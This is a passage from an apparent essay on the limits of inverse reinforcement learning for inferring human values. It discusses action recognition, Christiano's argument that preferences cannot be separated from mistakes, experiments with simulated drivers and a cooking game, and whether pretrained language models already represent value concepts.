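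Most records of human life are much harder to use for IRL. Steinhardt and Evans describe a video in which somebody attacks an airline pilot, who hits back. The blow might be a reflex, or it might be a choice that reveals something about the pilot's values. A program that turns the video into a list of actions has to classify the blow before IRL can begin. Logs of computer use don't require this step, but they omit people who rarely use computers and contain little information about physical activities. They may also show someone reading course notes every evening but not the exam they are studying for.

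The simulated drivers show why Russell's insistence on uncertainty is valuable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite his principles, but their algorithm returns a single set of weights. An algorithm that kept every set consistent with the routes would remain uncertain whether a driver cared about fuel or time, and it could ask the driver about a road where the two conflict.

But this uncertainty covers only the three values on the list. If the list omits something the driver cares about, as in the school example, the machine would also have to be uncertain whether the list is complete, much as FERL's robot is when its features cannot explain a push.

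### Whether even perfect records would be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raises a more fundamental objection in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, which removes the shortage of data and the difficulty of recognising actions. He argues that even then, nobody knows a general way to work out even roughly what the person wants.

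He reasons that people make mistakes, so a machine that treats everything a person does as an expression of their preferences can at best imitate that person, mistakes included. To help them do better, it needs a model of which actions are mistakes, and the table does not contain one. Asking the person doesn't help, because the table already includes every answer they would give, and people can be wrong about themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from biases supports this conclusion.

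The simulated drivers and firefighters cannot be used to test this objection, because they act on their assigned values without systematic mistakes. Human behaviour is easier to misinterpret. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew it was closed would infer that they wanted a walk. Similarly, someone who takes an ineffective drug may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects.

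The onion game has the same weakness. A participant who suspected the other chef was a program might have kept every onion, and this would have appeared in the fitted reward as a lack of altruism. Another might have been too busy learning the controls to notice the call for help. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine what participants believed about the other player or how they intended to treat it. More rounds would make the average more precise but would not correct either error.

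IRL can still be useful despite Christiano's argument. A reasonable account of one common bias can prevent a serious error, as with the person who put off an important report. In a narrow task, the most important biases may be few and well known. This is less likely when the aim is to learn everything people value, and in both cases someone still has to supply the account of each bias.

Success on a narrow task is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm can learn values missing from its feature list. The new kitchens used the same 18 features as the old one, and the donation game worked because people translated two of the features. Neither test required the algorithm to recognise a consideration its designers had not thought of.

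### Value concepts in pretrained models

A newer reply is that researchers no longer need to list the values. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people praise, blame and justify one another, so they may already represent concepts such as dignity, loyalty and fairness. On this view, behaviour is needed only to infer which of these concepts matter to a person and how much.

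The reply partly answers the objection about missing features. A language model could easily suggest that onions and money are both resources, which Oliveira and colleagues had to specify by hand. Given a description of the kitchen, it might also propose features they left out, such as whether the other chef has asked for help or has helped before. The reply answers Christiano less well, because having a concept of loyalty is not enough to tell whether a particular act was loyal, habitual or mistaken. The *Deep Value Benchmark* also suggests that a model can have a concept without being able to infer it from someone's choices.

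A model's concept may also differ from that of the people it observes. Oliveira and colleagues turned to IRL partly because they think that training on text from across the internet produces "one-size-fits-all" systems. A model trained on text about both kinds of fairness must still infer which one a particular group means.

Behaviour in the kitchen could help show how a player understands fairness. A player who sees it as reciprocity would share more after receiving help, while one who sees it as an equal division of work would share from the start, because the other chef has further to walk. The rise in sharing among participants who had received onions fits reciprocity. But these participants had also just experienced how much time an onion on the bridge saves, so they may simply have learned how useful their help would be. Adding a group that watches one chef help another but receives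 no help itself could separate the two explanations.
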